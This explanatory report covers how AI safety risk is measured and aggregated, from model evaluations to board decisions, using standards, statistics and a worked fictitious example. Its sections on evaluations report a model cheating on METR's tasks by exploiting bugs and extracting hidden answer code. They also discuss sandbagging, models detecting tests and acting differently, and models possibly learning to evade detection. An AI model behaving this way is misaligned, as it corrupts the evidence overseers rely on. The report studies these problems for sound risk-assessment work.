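# Measuring and aggregating AI safety risk, from model evaluations to board reports

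## What is being measured, and who needs the answer

AI safety risk assessment means estimating what harm an AI model might do, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be, so that somebody can decide what to do about the model. Most of its vocabulary comes from older fields such as product safety, aviation and nuclear power. Much of the recent work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, because the same model can write software, answer medical questions and help a criminal.

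The data used to measure AI safety risk comes mainly from model evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. An evaluation team gives a model a set of tasks and counts the results. It might find that the model solved 41 of 60 hacking exercises, or gave a dangerous reply in 3% of simulated conversations with suicidal users. A large developer may run hundreds of these tests, and many of the scores measure such different things that they can't be compared directly.

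A board of directors has to decide whether to release the model, restrict it to some customers or spend more on safeguards. To do that, its members need to know how many people the model is likely to hurt, how badly, and whether the total harm is more than the company should accept. They can't work this out from a pass rate such as 41 out of 60. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) make the more general point in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that capability tests measure what a model can do and cannot express risk on their own.

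### Hazard, harm and two meanings of risk

People use the basic terms in several senses, so OPSS, Britain's product-safety regulator, wrote a lexicon to define what its own staff mean by them. For safety work, a good place to start is *Safety aspects* (2014), usually cited as Guide 51. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it jointly for people who draft safety standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. A chatbot that people confide in is a hazard in this sense even if it never hurts anyone.

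That definition of harm is a little narrow for AI. Discrimination and loss of privacy can wrong people without affecting their health, and Ziosi and colleagues note that frontier models may also cause diffuse societal harms, such as the erosion of trust. A better definition for AI is injury or damage to people, property, rights or society.

Severity is how bad a harm is if it happens, and likelihood is the chance that it happens. Guide 51 breaks likelihood into people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. For a chatbot that people in crisis write to, exposure depends on how many of them use it. The hazardous event is a reply that makes matters worse, and a friend or crisis line may still prevent or limit the harm. Testing the chatbot's replies gives evidence about how often it gives such a reply, but almost none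 about how many people in crisis use it or how many of them someone else reaches in time.

*Risk Management* (2022), the Bureau of Indian Standards' identical edition of ISO's risk management vocabulary, uses "likelihood" to mean a probability between 0 and 1, a frequency (events per unit of time) or a description in general terms. Statisticians use the word in a more technical sense, which occasionally causes confusion when they join a risk team.

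The standards define risk differently. Guide 51 defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), usually cited as ISO 31000, gives guidelines for organisations of every kind and defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be positive or negative. Suppose that a developer holds a model back for two months to build better safeguards. Under Guide 51, the risk has gone down. Under ISO 31000, the delay also creates a risk because it threatens a sales target, and management would have to weigh that risk against the risk of harm. ISO 31000 can still cover harm to outsiders, since an organisation can include health and safety among its objectives and should take account of its obligations and stakeholders' views. But it considers harm through the organisation's objectives, whereas Guide 51 deals only with harm.

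The difference affects what counts as dealing with a risk. ISO 31000's options include buying insurance and taking on more risk to pursue an opportunity. An insurance policy that covered the developer against lawsuits from fraud victims would qualify, though it wouldn't prevent any fraud. Guide 51 allows only measures that remove hazards or reduce risk, in a fixed order of priority: safer design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. Ziosi and colleagues take their overall structure from ISO 31000 but prefer Guide 51 for the content. They leave out risk transfer and risk acceptance because neither reduces harm. That seems the right choice for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release.

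Guide 51's definition of risk doesn't specify a time period, so it doesn't distinguish a 1% chance of a death per day from a 1% chance per century, which are very different risks. A usable definition of risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, over a stated period.

Inherent risk is the risk before safeguards are counted, and residual risk is what remains afterward. Guide 51 and ISO's vocabulary both define residual risk, but neither has an entry for inherent risk, a term from corporate risk management. NIST's *Inherent Risk*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, describes it as the risk to an entity when management has taken no deliberate action to alter its severity.

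The line between inherent and residual risk is less clear for an AI model than those definitions suggest. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and that training becomes part of the model, unlike a separate filter that blocks bad outputs. Guide 51 lists safer design among the measures that reduce risk, which implies that refusal training is a safeguard too. If so, inherent risk is the risk the model would pose without that training, and a team that tests the version with it is already measuring something closer to residual risk. Residual risk can also include risk that nobody has identified, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, and no estimate will include that part.

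### From test to report

Several steps lie between a pass rate and a board's decision. A test shows how the AI model behaved on set tasks. A risk model describes the steps from that behaviour to a harm, with an estimate for each step, and so turns the test result into a risk estimate, such as a number of extra deaths a year. Risk aggregation combines the estimates for different harms into an overall picture. Somebody compares that picture with a limit, which reflects how much risk the company is willing to take (its risk appetite). A decision follows, and the people who oversee the decision-makers receive a report of the decision and the evidence.

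ISO 31000 contains much the same sequence under other names. In the standards, "risk evaluation" means comparing an estimated risk with the criteria for accepting it, whereas AI developers use "evaluation" for the test at the opposite end of the sequence. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) warns that readers can easily conflate the two. A director who hears that "the evaluations are complete" might reasonably believe that the company has judged the risk acceptable, when it has only run the tests.

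Under Guide 51, the assessor also repeats the sequence, estimating the risk and reducing it until it is tolerable. The decision can involve more than whether to release. ISO (2018) lists doing nothing further, considering ways to treat the risk, analysing it further, keeping existing controls and reconsidering the objectives. A board that receives a vague estimate can send it back for further analysis, an option that probably gets less use than it deserves.

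Executives and directors need different things from the chain. ISO makes top management accountable for managing risk and oversight bodies accountable for overseeing risk management. An executive choosing between two safeguards needs to know which one prevents more harm for the money. A director needs to know whether total risk is within the limit, how far to trust the estimate, and what the executives have left out. Companies divide these roles differently. In the policies that Ziosi and colleagues examined in 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on some measures with the chief executive, and shared plans with the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI had an internal Safety Advisory Group and a board committee with an oversight role.

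Those policies were frontier safety frameworks, which are developers' published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. The memo compared five of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta) with the international standards. It found that they tended to leave unclear how test results become estimates of likelihood and severity, and how several results combine into a level of risk. The 2026 paper by Ziosi and colleagues reports a similar gap at the next step. Frameworks mostly accept or reject risks one at a time, and the criteria for accepting the total risk are often absent or implicit. It isn't settled whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. Developers have put less work into the steps that would let a board use test results than into the tests themselves.

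### An example developer

The following example, with a fictitious developer and model, helps show what those steps involve. The figures are also invented. They are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates for any real system. The developer has one model and three inherent risks, each stated per year and as an addition to what would happen without the model.

| Risk | Harm | Likelihood in a year | Severity of each event | Expected toll in a year |
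|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fraud carried out with the model's help | 200 extra frauds | $1 million lost | $200 million |
| B | Death after a badly handled crisis conversation | 20 extra deaths | 1 death | 20 deaths |
| C | An attack that kills on a mass scale | 1 chance in 100,000 | 1 million deaths | 10 deaths |

The expected toll is likelihood multiplied by severity. For C that is 1,000,000 ÷ 100,000, or 10 deaths a year, half the toll of B.

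The figure of 10 deaths a year for C is an average. C kills nobody in 99,999 years out of 100,000 and a million people in the remaining one, while B kills about 20 people every year. Over ten years B would kill around 200 people, and the chance that C had happened at all would still be only about 1 in 10,000. After a few years the developer could compare its estimate for B with actual deaths, though it would have to work out which of them the model had caused. For C, a decade without an attack would be almost no evidence about whether 1 in 100,000 was right. A kills nobody, and the table doesn't specify how many dollars of fraud should weigh as much as one death.

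### Keeping the figures comparable

ISO asks organisations to consider time-related factors, consistent use of measurements, and how they will account for combinations of risks when they set their criteria for judging risk. This is easy to get wrong when separate teams work on fraud, mental health and weapons.

Ziosi and colleagues note that test scores can shift with small differences in prompting and implementation, and that testers may give a model fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have. If the fraud team tests the model with web access and the weapons team tests it without, the two scores are for different products. For the scores to be consistent, both teams need to test the same version of the model, with the access and tools that its users will get.

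The next step is the risk estimate, where the unit and the period have to match. Suppose the team responsible for C reports per decade because a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 looks too small to take seriously. The chance becomes roughly 1 in 10,000 and the expected toll 100 deaths. C now looks five times as bad as B, which has an expected toll of 20 deaths per year, but over the same period C is half as bad. Neither team has made a mistake in its own work. Units can mislead in the same way if one team counts deaths and another counts "serious incidents" that include deaths, injuries and near misses.

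Baselines are harder to police. Many developers report marginal risk, the risk that a model adds compared with some chosen alternative. Ziosi and colleagues found them choosing very different alternatives: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's. If the example developer releases a successor and deaths under B rise from 20 a year to 22, the marginal risk is 22 deaths a year compared with a world without the model, but 2 compared with the previous model. A developer that always used its previous model as the baseline could report a small increase every year while the yearly toll climbed without limit. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this "boiling frog" dynamic across the whole industry.

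Risk estimates can be combined only if they all measure risk before safeguards or all measure it after. If a filter prevented half the deaths under B, and the mental health team reported its residual figure of 10 while the weapons team reported its inherent figure of 10, the two risks would look equal only because one figure accounted for safeguards and the other didn't.

Teams may also handle uncertainty differently, with one reporting its best guess and another a deliberately cautious figure. If 1 in 100,000 were the cautious figure for C and the best guess were 1 in a million, C's expected toll using the best guess would be 1 death a year, a twentieth of B's instead of half. Either convention is defensible, but a sum that mixes them has no clear meaning. ISO asks analysts to consider sensitivity and confidence levels, and to document differences of opinion, assumptions and exclusions and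 pass them on to decision makers. This is probably the information most likely to be lost before it reaches them, because a single number is easier to fit on a slide than a disagreement between experts.

A limit is useful only if it is stated in the same terms as the estimate. US aviation limits failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour, so an engineer knows exactly what to calculate. A yearly limit on expected deaths would apply to B and C but not to A. Many AI developers instead use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger a required response and are not expressed in deaths or dollars. The decision and the report also have to refer to the model as the company will release it. If the board approves a model based on a residual risk figure that assumes a filter, and a product team later switches the filter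 off for large customers, the board has accepted a risk that nobody estimated.

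## What a single model evaluation can show

Developers run four main kinds of test on a model. A capability test measures what the model can do at its best. A propensity test measures how often the model behaves a certain way when it could do otherwise, such as giving a dangerous reply to a person in crisis. A safeguard test measures how often attackers get past the refusal training and filters that should stop them. A human uplift trial gives some people access to the model and others none, then compares how many in each group complete a task.

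| Kind of test | Typical output | Part of the risk it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test | 41 of 60 hacking exercises solved | Whether the model could contribute to the harm at all |
| Test of tendencies | A dangerous reply in 3% of simulated crisis conversations | How often the hazardous event happens |
| Safeguard test | 2 of 200 attacks succeeded | How far safeguards bring residual risk below inherent risk |
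| Human uplift trial | Success rates with and without the model | How much the model raises a person's chance of causing the harm |

The example developer's mental health team would rely mostly on tests of the model's tendencies, because people in crisis aren't trying to get harmful replies out of it. The weapons team needs capability tests, safeguard tests and, if it can afford them, uplift trials. None of these tests measures how many people will attempt fraud or an attack.

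Cost strongly influences which tests a developer runs. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum on its members' practices, describes a range of options. The cheapest is to compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of an earlier model that the developer judged safe to release. If the new model scores consistently lower in biology, the developer may conclude that it is no more dangerous. If it scores higher, the developer can test the model for a specific skill that experts think holds attackers back, such as laboratory technique. The developer can also simulate a large part of an attack, comparing novices who use the model with novices who don't. The simulation gives the most direct evidence but takes the most time and money.

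### The precision of a pass rate

Suppose the model solves 41 of 60 hacking exercises, a pass rate of 68%. Another 60 exercises of the same sort would probably give a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool, and the score as an estimate of how the model would do on the whole pool. The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the true figure. For a pass rate p on n independent questions, it is

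√(p(1 − p) / n)

For 41 passes out of 60, the standard error is about 6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 57% to 80%. A model with a true pass rate of either 60% or 75% could easily get this score.

The formula assumes that questions are independent, which often isn't true. Reading tests have several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will probably get several of them wrong. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller computed a standard error of 1.34 points when he accounted for this grouping and 0.44 when he ignored it. Tripling the standard error is equivalent to losing about eight-ninths of the questions, so DROP provides roughly as much information as 1,000 independent questions.

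Writers of safety tests often produce many prompts by rewording a few templates. Results from the same template can be correlated, so the test provides less evidence than the same number of independent prompts would. To correct for this, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a standard method that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1, a test of 1,000 prompts provides about as much evidence as 290 independent ones.

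Detecting a small difference between two models takes a large test. In Miller's worked example, a test needs 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 percentage points, even when both models answer the same questions and the analyst compares them question by question. With 60 exercises, a slightly more capable new model could easily score a few points lower than the old one. Asking each question several times helps only up to a point, because it reduces the randomness in the model's answers but not in the choice of questions. In another of Miller's examples, repetition can cut the variance by at most two-thirds.

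### Zero failures

The standard error formula fails at a score of zero, which is the score safety teams often hope for. If p is 0, the formula gives a standard error of 0, as though the team knew the true failure rate exactly.

Suppose the mental health team runs 1,000 independent simulated crisis conversations and finds no dangerous reply. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of 1,000 clean results would be (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so about 0.3% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For n conversations with no failures, the bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

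A rate of 0.3% would mean 30,000 dangerous replies in 10 million similar conversations. This is an upper bound, and the true number might be zero. But a model that failed once in 10,000 conversations would pass the same test about 90% of the time, and would still give around 1,000 dangerous replies in the 10 million.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same multiplication, requests times failure rate, and describes it as a first approximation that assumes independent requests under fixed conditions. It repeats the calculation under three definitions of failure, the narrowest of which counts only harmful replies. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for adverse effects when they report finding none. In the evaluation example, if the team's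 automated grader misses half of all dangerous replies, the upper bound doubles to about 0.6%.

Kaur calculates how much a test with no failures should change someone's mind about a model's failure rate. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model gets through a test of that size without failing, the odds that its failure rate is 0.5% rather than 1% rise by a factor of about 14. The odds that the rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1% rise by a factor of only 1.3. Tests of ordinary size are therefore quite good evidence about common failures but very poor evidence about rare ones. A team needs about 300,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 requests.

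For a harm like C, where one success could kill a million people, the average failure rate matters less than the chance that at least one request succeeds. If one request in 10 million succeeds, 10 million requests carry a 63% chance of at least one success. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each request's probability of producing a harmful output, even when the request seems to fail, and extrapolate from the ten riskiest requests. When they extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of their misuse forecasts. That margin is wide, but such a forecast is much more informative than a small test that records no harmful outputs.

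### When real requests differ from the test

Jones and colleagues assume that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution, and the figure of 30,000 depends on the same assumption. Kaur shows that without some assumption linking the two, a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use. The model might fail on a type of request that makes up almost none of the test but most of the real traffic. For example, a simulated crisis conversation might be ten messages long and explicit about suicide, while a real one might go on for weeks and never mention it.

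Kaur also compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user requests. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real requests. But those requests came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show whether the test sets resemble real attacks, which is what matters for C. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the test sets with.

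Failures tend to cluster on a small group of prompts, so a test's failure rate depends on its mix of requests. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of the combinations of prompt and model produced no failure in three attempts, and a small group of prompts accounted for most of the failures. The failure rate in use will be higher than in the test if real users send that kind of prompt more often than the test's writers did, and lower if they send it less often.

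Attackers also learn from each refusal and change their approach, so Kaur counts an expert's whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred probes. A safeguard team that reports "no successes in 100 attempts" has a sample of one if the same person made all 100.

OpenAI has tried to narrow the gap by taking earlier users' conversations and having a new model write the next reply. According to the company's post on the method, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release*, it correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after the release of GPT-5.4. Predictions from deliberately challenging prompts were right 54% of the time. The work drew on about 1.3 million conversations, and the researchers fixed their GPT-5.4 predictions before they looked at real usage, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers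 want to predict how often AI models will fail before*. Fixing the predictions first makes the result more convincing, though OpenAI was testing its own method. Old conversations can't include uses that people invent for a new model, and even if 1.3 million conversations showed no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 1 in 430,000. The method therefore suits B much better than C.

### An uplift trial in a biology laboratory

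Uplift trials come closer to real harm than the other tests because they measure what people achieve. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest public trial in a physical laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 could use the internet but no AI tools. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without instruction on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

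Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to tell whether the models had a large effect or none. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from the models cutting the success rate by three-quarters to more than doubling it. The researchers had planned the trial around success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. They calculated afterward that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

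Other results suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with AI models succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The group with AI models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. This is probably the best single estimate in the study, though it deserves less weight than one from an analysis fixed in advance.

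The 1.4 describes one typical task, so the example developer's weapons team would exaggerate the effect by multiplying it across several tasks. The same statistical model gave 1.32 for the three core tasks together. The team would also need to keep the whole interval with the estimate, because the interval's upper end is three and a half times its lower end. A later stage of the work turns the estimate into a probability of harm.

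The trial's conditions also limit what the team can infer. The AI models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers, so the result is closer to inherent risk than to residual risk. But many participants were not skilled at using the models. Forty percent of the people with access never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The models also date from mid-2025, so a developer deciding whether to release a 2026 model can't assume that the estimate still holds.

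### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, published its attempt to measure the capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the evaluation used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR uses the results to estimate a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time.

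Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
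|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

Each rule has a flaw. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so counting cheating as failure can understate its ability. Counting it as success credits the model with software work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. More runs would narrow the intervals within each row, but the estimates would still differ between rows because each rule measures something different.

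METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged from these that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. That judgement seems reasonable, but it relies much more on OpenAI's own evidence than a successful measurement would have. OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication. METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions and cautions readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

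The cheating is also evidence about the model's tendencies, although METR set out to measure capability. METR notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate in the evaluation doesn't directly show how often the model would cheat in ordinary use. METR was somewhat reassured that the bad behaviour was so visible, since this suggests that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. It might worry more if a later model cheated much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.

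### Errors that more samples don't remove

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do by giving it good prompts, suitable tools and enough attempts. If testers do this badly, a low score reflects their testing rather than the model's ability, and running more questions in the same way makes the score more precise without correcting the error. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to check whether a low score comes from refusals or from sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

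Kaur suggests a further check called a positive control, in which the team runs the same procedure on a model known to have the ability and records how often the procedure reveals it. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such models but almost never publish the detection rate. The team also needs the rate for an acceptably safe model. If an attack succeeds against 90% of weak safeguards and 85% of strong ones, its success is little evidence that a safeguard is weak.

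Models can also recognise when they are being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to sort transcripts into tests and real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Recognising a test could bias results in either direction. A model might behave well because it has detected the test, or badly because it has worked out that its actions have no real consequences. In a capability test, it might deliberately underperform or cheat.

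Evidence is mixed on whether models that can recognise a test change their behaviour because of it. OpenAI researchers write that recognition has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers strengthened or weakened a model's awareness of being tested. In one, the size and direction of the change in safety-related behaviour varied across models. In another, adding or removing explicit remarks about being tested had at most small effects on open-weight models' answers.

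Counting such remarks only partly measures how often models recognise tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in roughly 9% of transcripts in one alignment evaluation. Li and colleagues note that models may recognise a test without mentioning it, so the true share could be higher. More realistic tests may help. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's full paper on its replay method, models judged replayed conversations to be tests about as often as real ones.

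A test is saturated when strong models all score near the maximum. If the old model solves 59 of 60 exercises and the new one solves all 60, the result can't show whether the new model is slightly better or far better. A saturated test also can't help rule out danger. A low score could reassure a developer, but a high one shows only that the model has passed the level of difficulty the test's writers had in mind. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers usually respond to saturation by writing harder variants or finding new tasks.

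Changing the test, however, breaks the comparison with earlier models. Suppose the example developer's current model solved 41 of 60 exercises, and its successor solves 50 of a revised 60 with web access added. The improvement could come from the model, the revised exercises or the web access, and more runs of the successor won't separate these effects. Li and colleagues found that even the choice of which model wrote the real-use transcripts could change their ranking of models. The developer can avoid most of this problem by also running the old model on the revised exercises with web access. If the old model is no longer available, the team should report the two scores separately and not describe the difference as a gain in capability.

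## From test results to estimated harm

To turn a test score into a risk estimate, somebody has to work out how the AI model's behaviour would change the amount of harm in the world. For a harm that a person has to attempt, such as fraud or an attack, the basic calculation is

added harm per year = attempts per year × change in the chance of success × harm per success

The example developer's figure for C, the attack that kills on a mass scale, comes from this formula. The weapons team estimates 0.02 serious attempts a year, or one every 50 years. It puts an attempt's chance of success at 0.10% without the model and 0.15% with it, a rise of 0.05 percentage points. Multiplying the two gives

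0.02 × 0.0005 = 0.00001

which is 1 chance in 100,000 a year. At a million deaths per success, the expected toll is 10 deaths a year.

Those 10 deaths are the marginal risk, which is the increase over a world without the model. With the same inputs, the baseline is 20 deaths a year (0.02 × 0.001 × 1,000,000) and the total with the model is 30. The formula also works for accidents. For B, the deaths after badly handled crisis conversations, the mental health team would count conversations with people in crisis instead of attempts, then estimate how much the model changes the chance that such a conversation ends in a death.

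Tests mostly inform the middle term. If the weapons team applied the novice trial's ratio for a typical task (1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62) to its 0.10% baseline, C would be 8 extra deaths a year, with an interval from 5 fewer to 32 more. Even that range is too narrow, because the calculation treats the number of attempts and the death toll as known and uses one laboratory task to represent a whole attack.

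### How errors carry through

The terms are multiplied together, so a tenfold error in any one makes the answer ten times too high or too low. Two such errors in the same direction make it a hundred times too high or too low.

| Attempts a year | Rise in chance of success | Chance of C in a year | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.05 points | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 points | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
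| 0.02 | 0.005 points | 1 in 1 million | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 points | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.002 | 0.005 points | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 |

C's estimated toll is 10 deaths a year, half of B's 20, but a single tenfold error could change it to 100, five times B's toll, or to 1, a twentieth of B's.

The rise in the chance of success is especially easy to get wrong, because it is a small difference between two small numbers. Nobody can directly measure the chance with the model, and a modest error in it would change C a lot. C would double if the true chance were 0.20% instead of 0.15%, and would fall by four-fifths if it were 0.11%.

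The formula also assumes a fixed number of attempts, but more people may try if a model makes attacks easier. If attempts rose from 0.02 to 0.03 a year, there would be 45 deaths a year with the model, and the increase over the baseline would be 25 instead of 10. A fuller risk model therefore estimates every term both with and without AI.

### Scenarios and steps

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a more systematic way to produce these inputs. Most of the team work at SaferAI, a research organisation that specialises in AI risk management. They developed the method on cyberattacks, where it estimates the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success.

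The first task is to choose which attacks to model. Murray and colleagues describe an attack by who carries it out, whom it targets and what method it uses, and their example categories give 560 combinations. They keep combinations that have been common and drop implausible ones, such as amateur hackers breaking into well-guarded defence systems. They acknowledge that this favours familiar attacks over new ones, such as an AI agent attacking on its own initiative, but argue that new kinds will make up little of the risk over the next 12 months. That assumption is reasonable for fraud but weaker for C, which has very little history to select from. Even so, choosing scenarios this way is more than most organisations do, since according to Ziosi and colleagues, most don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

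The team then splits each scenario into steps. Fault tree analysis works backward from the harm to the events it requires, while event tree analysis starts from an initial event and follows the ways it could develop. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) traces the large-scale use of both to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety. Four years later, a chain of equipment failures and human errors caused the accident at Three Mile Island. Older methods had struggled to predict such accidents because they checked a plant against a short list of severe failures.

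Suppose an attempt at C has three necessary steps, and each has a 10% chance of success if the earlier ones have succeeded. The team's baseline is the chance of completing all three, which is 10% × 10% × 10%, or 0.10%. If the AI model raises one step to 15%, the overall chance becomes 0.15%. If it raised all three to 15%, the overall chance would be about 0.34%, and the added deaths from C would be 47.5 a year instead of 10. The team therefore needs to know which steps the model helps with as well as how much it helps.

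An attacker can sometimes complete a step in more than one way. If the attacker can try two independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). If trying one route rules out the other, perhaps because a failed attempt would expose the attacker, the chance stays at 10%.

Splitting the process into steps also shows where an AI model could make the most difference. If AI made success certain, a step that already succeeds 85% of the time would improve by a factor of only 1.18, while one that succeeds 10% of the time would improve tenfold. To save effort, Murray and colleagues don't estimate AI's effect on steps with a baseline success rate above 85%.

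Finer steps are easier to match with particular tests, but experts estimating them may each picture a different attack, so the combined figure may not describe any attack that could really happen. A detailed list of steps will also miss some routes that an expert might have considered when estimating one overall probability. Murray and colleagues stop splitting a step once an expert can reasonably estimate it.

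### The baseline without AI

For cyberattacks, the baseline comes from past frequencies, incident reports and case studies, and an expert in the field then reviews it. Murray and colleagues tested this review by secretly changing three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This is mildly reassuring, but the test involved only one person, and his noticing the altered figures doesn't show that the other nine were right.

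The baseline for C is much harder to estimate. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on their frequency, but the limit is very loose. By the rule of three, 50 years without a successful attack would give a 95% upper bound of about 6% a year. The weapons team's baseline of 1 in 50,000 a year is 3,000 times lower, so the team can't use the historical record to determine whether its figure is right or a hundred times too low.

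### From scores to probabilities

The method then links test scores to the steps. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable proxy for the level of a risk, and here it is usually a benchmark score. Murray and colleagues consider red-teaming (having experts try to elicit harmful behaviour) and uplift studies more comprehensive, but they use benchmarks because these are cheap to rerun on each new model.

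Experts estimate an attacker's chance of success because no formula can derive it from a benchmark score. They look at a benchmark task and imagine an AI model that can reliably solve it and everything easier, but usually fails at anything harder. They then estimate the chance that an attacker with full access to this model would complete a given step of the attack. Repeating this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty produces a rough curve. When a new AI model comes out, the developer can find its score on the curve and read off the probability without consulting the experts again.

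The experts follow a procedure called IDEA, for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and how confident they are that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. They discuss their answers and reasons as a group, then privately revise their estimates. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and the experts don't have to agree.

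According to Murray and colleagues, Luca Righetti has made a similar conversion for biological risk, starting from hypothetical results. He asks how much the probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise if AI increased the share of science undergraduates with a certain laboratory ability by 10 percentage points. The weapons team's calculation for C has the same form.

### Combining the estimates by simulation

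Every input now has a range instead of a single value, and Monte Carlo simulation combines these ranges into an estimate of harm. In each run, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every input from that expert's ranges, and calculates the resulting harm. Using one expert per run avoids mixing a pessimist's estimates with an optimist's. After thousands of runs, the results show how often each level of harm came up. Multiplying only the best guesses would ignore the ranges, and multiplying only the highest values would assume that every best guess was too low at once.

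Suppose the weapons team is 90% sure that each of its two uncertain inputs for C, the number of attempts and the rise in the chance of success, is within a factor of ten of its middle guess. Suppose also that the errors are independent and lognormally distributed, so a guess is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low. The simulation's 90% range for the yearly chance of C would then extend a factor of about 26 either side of 1 in 100,000, from roughly 1 in 2.6 million to 1 in 3,900.

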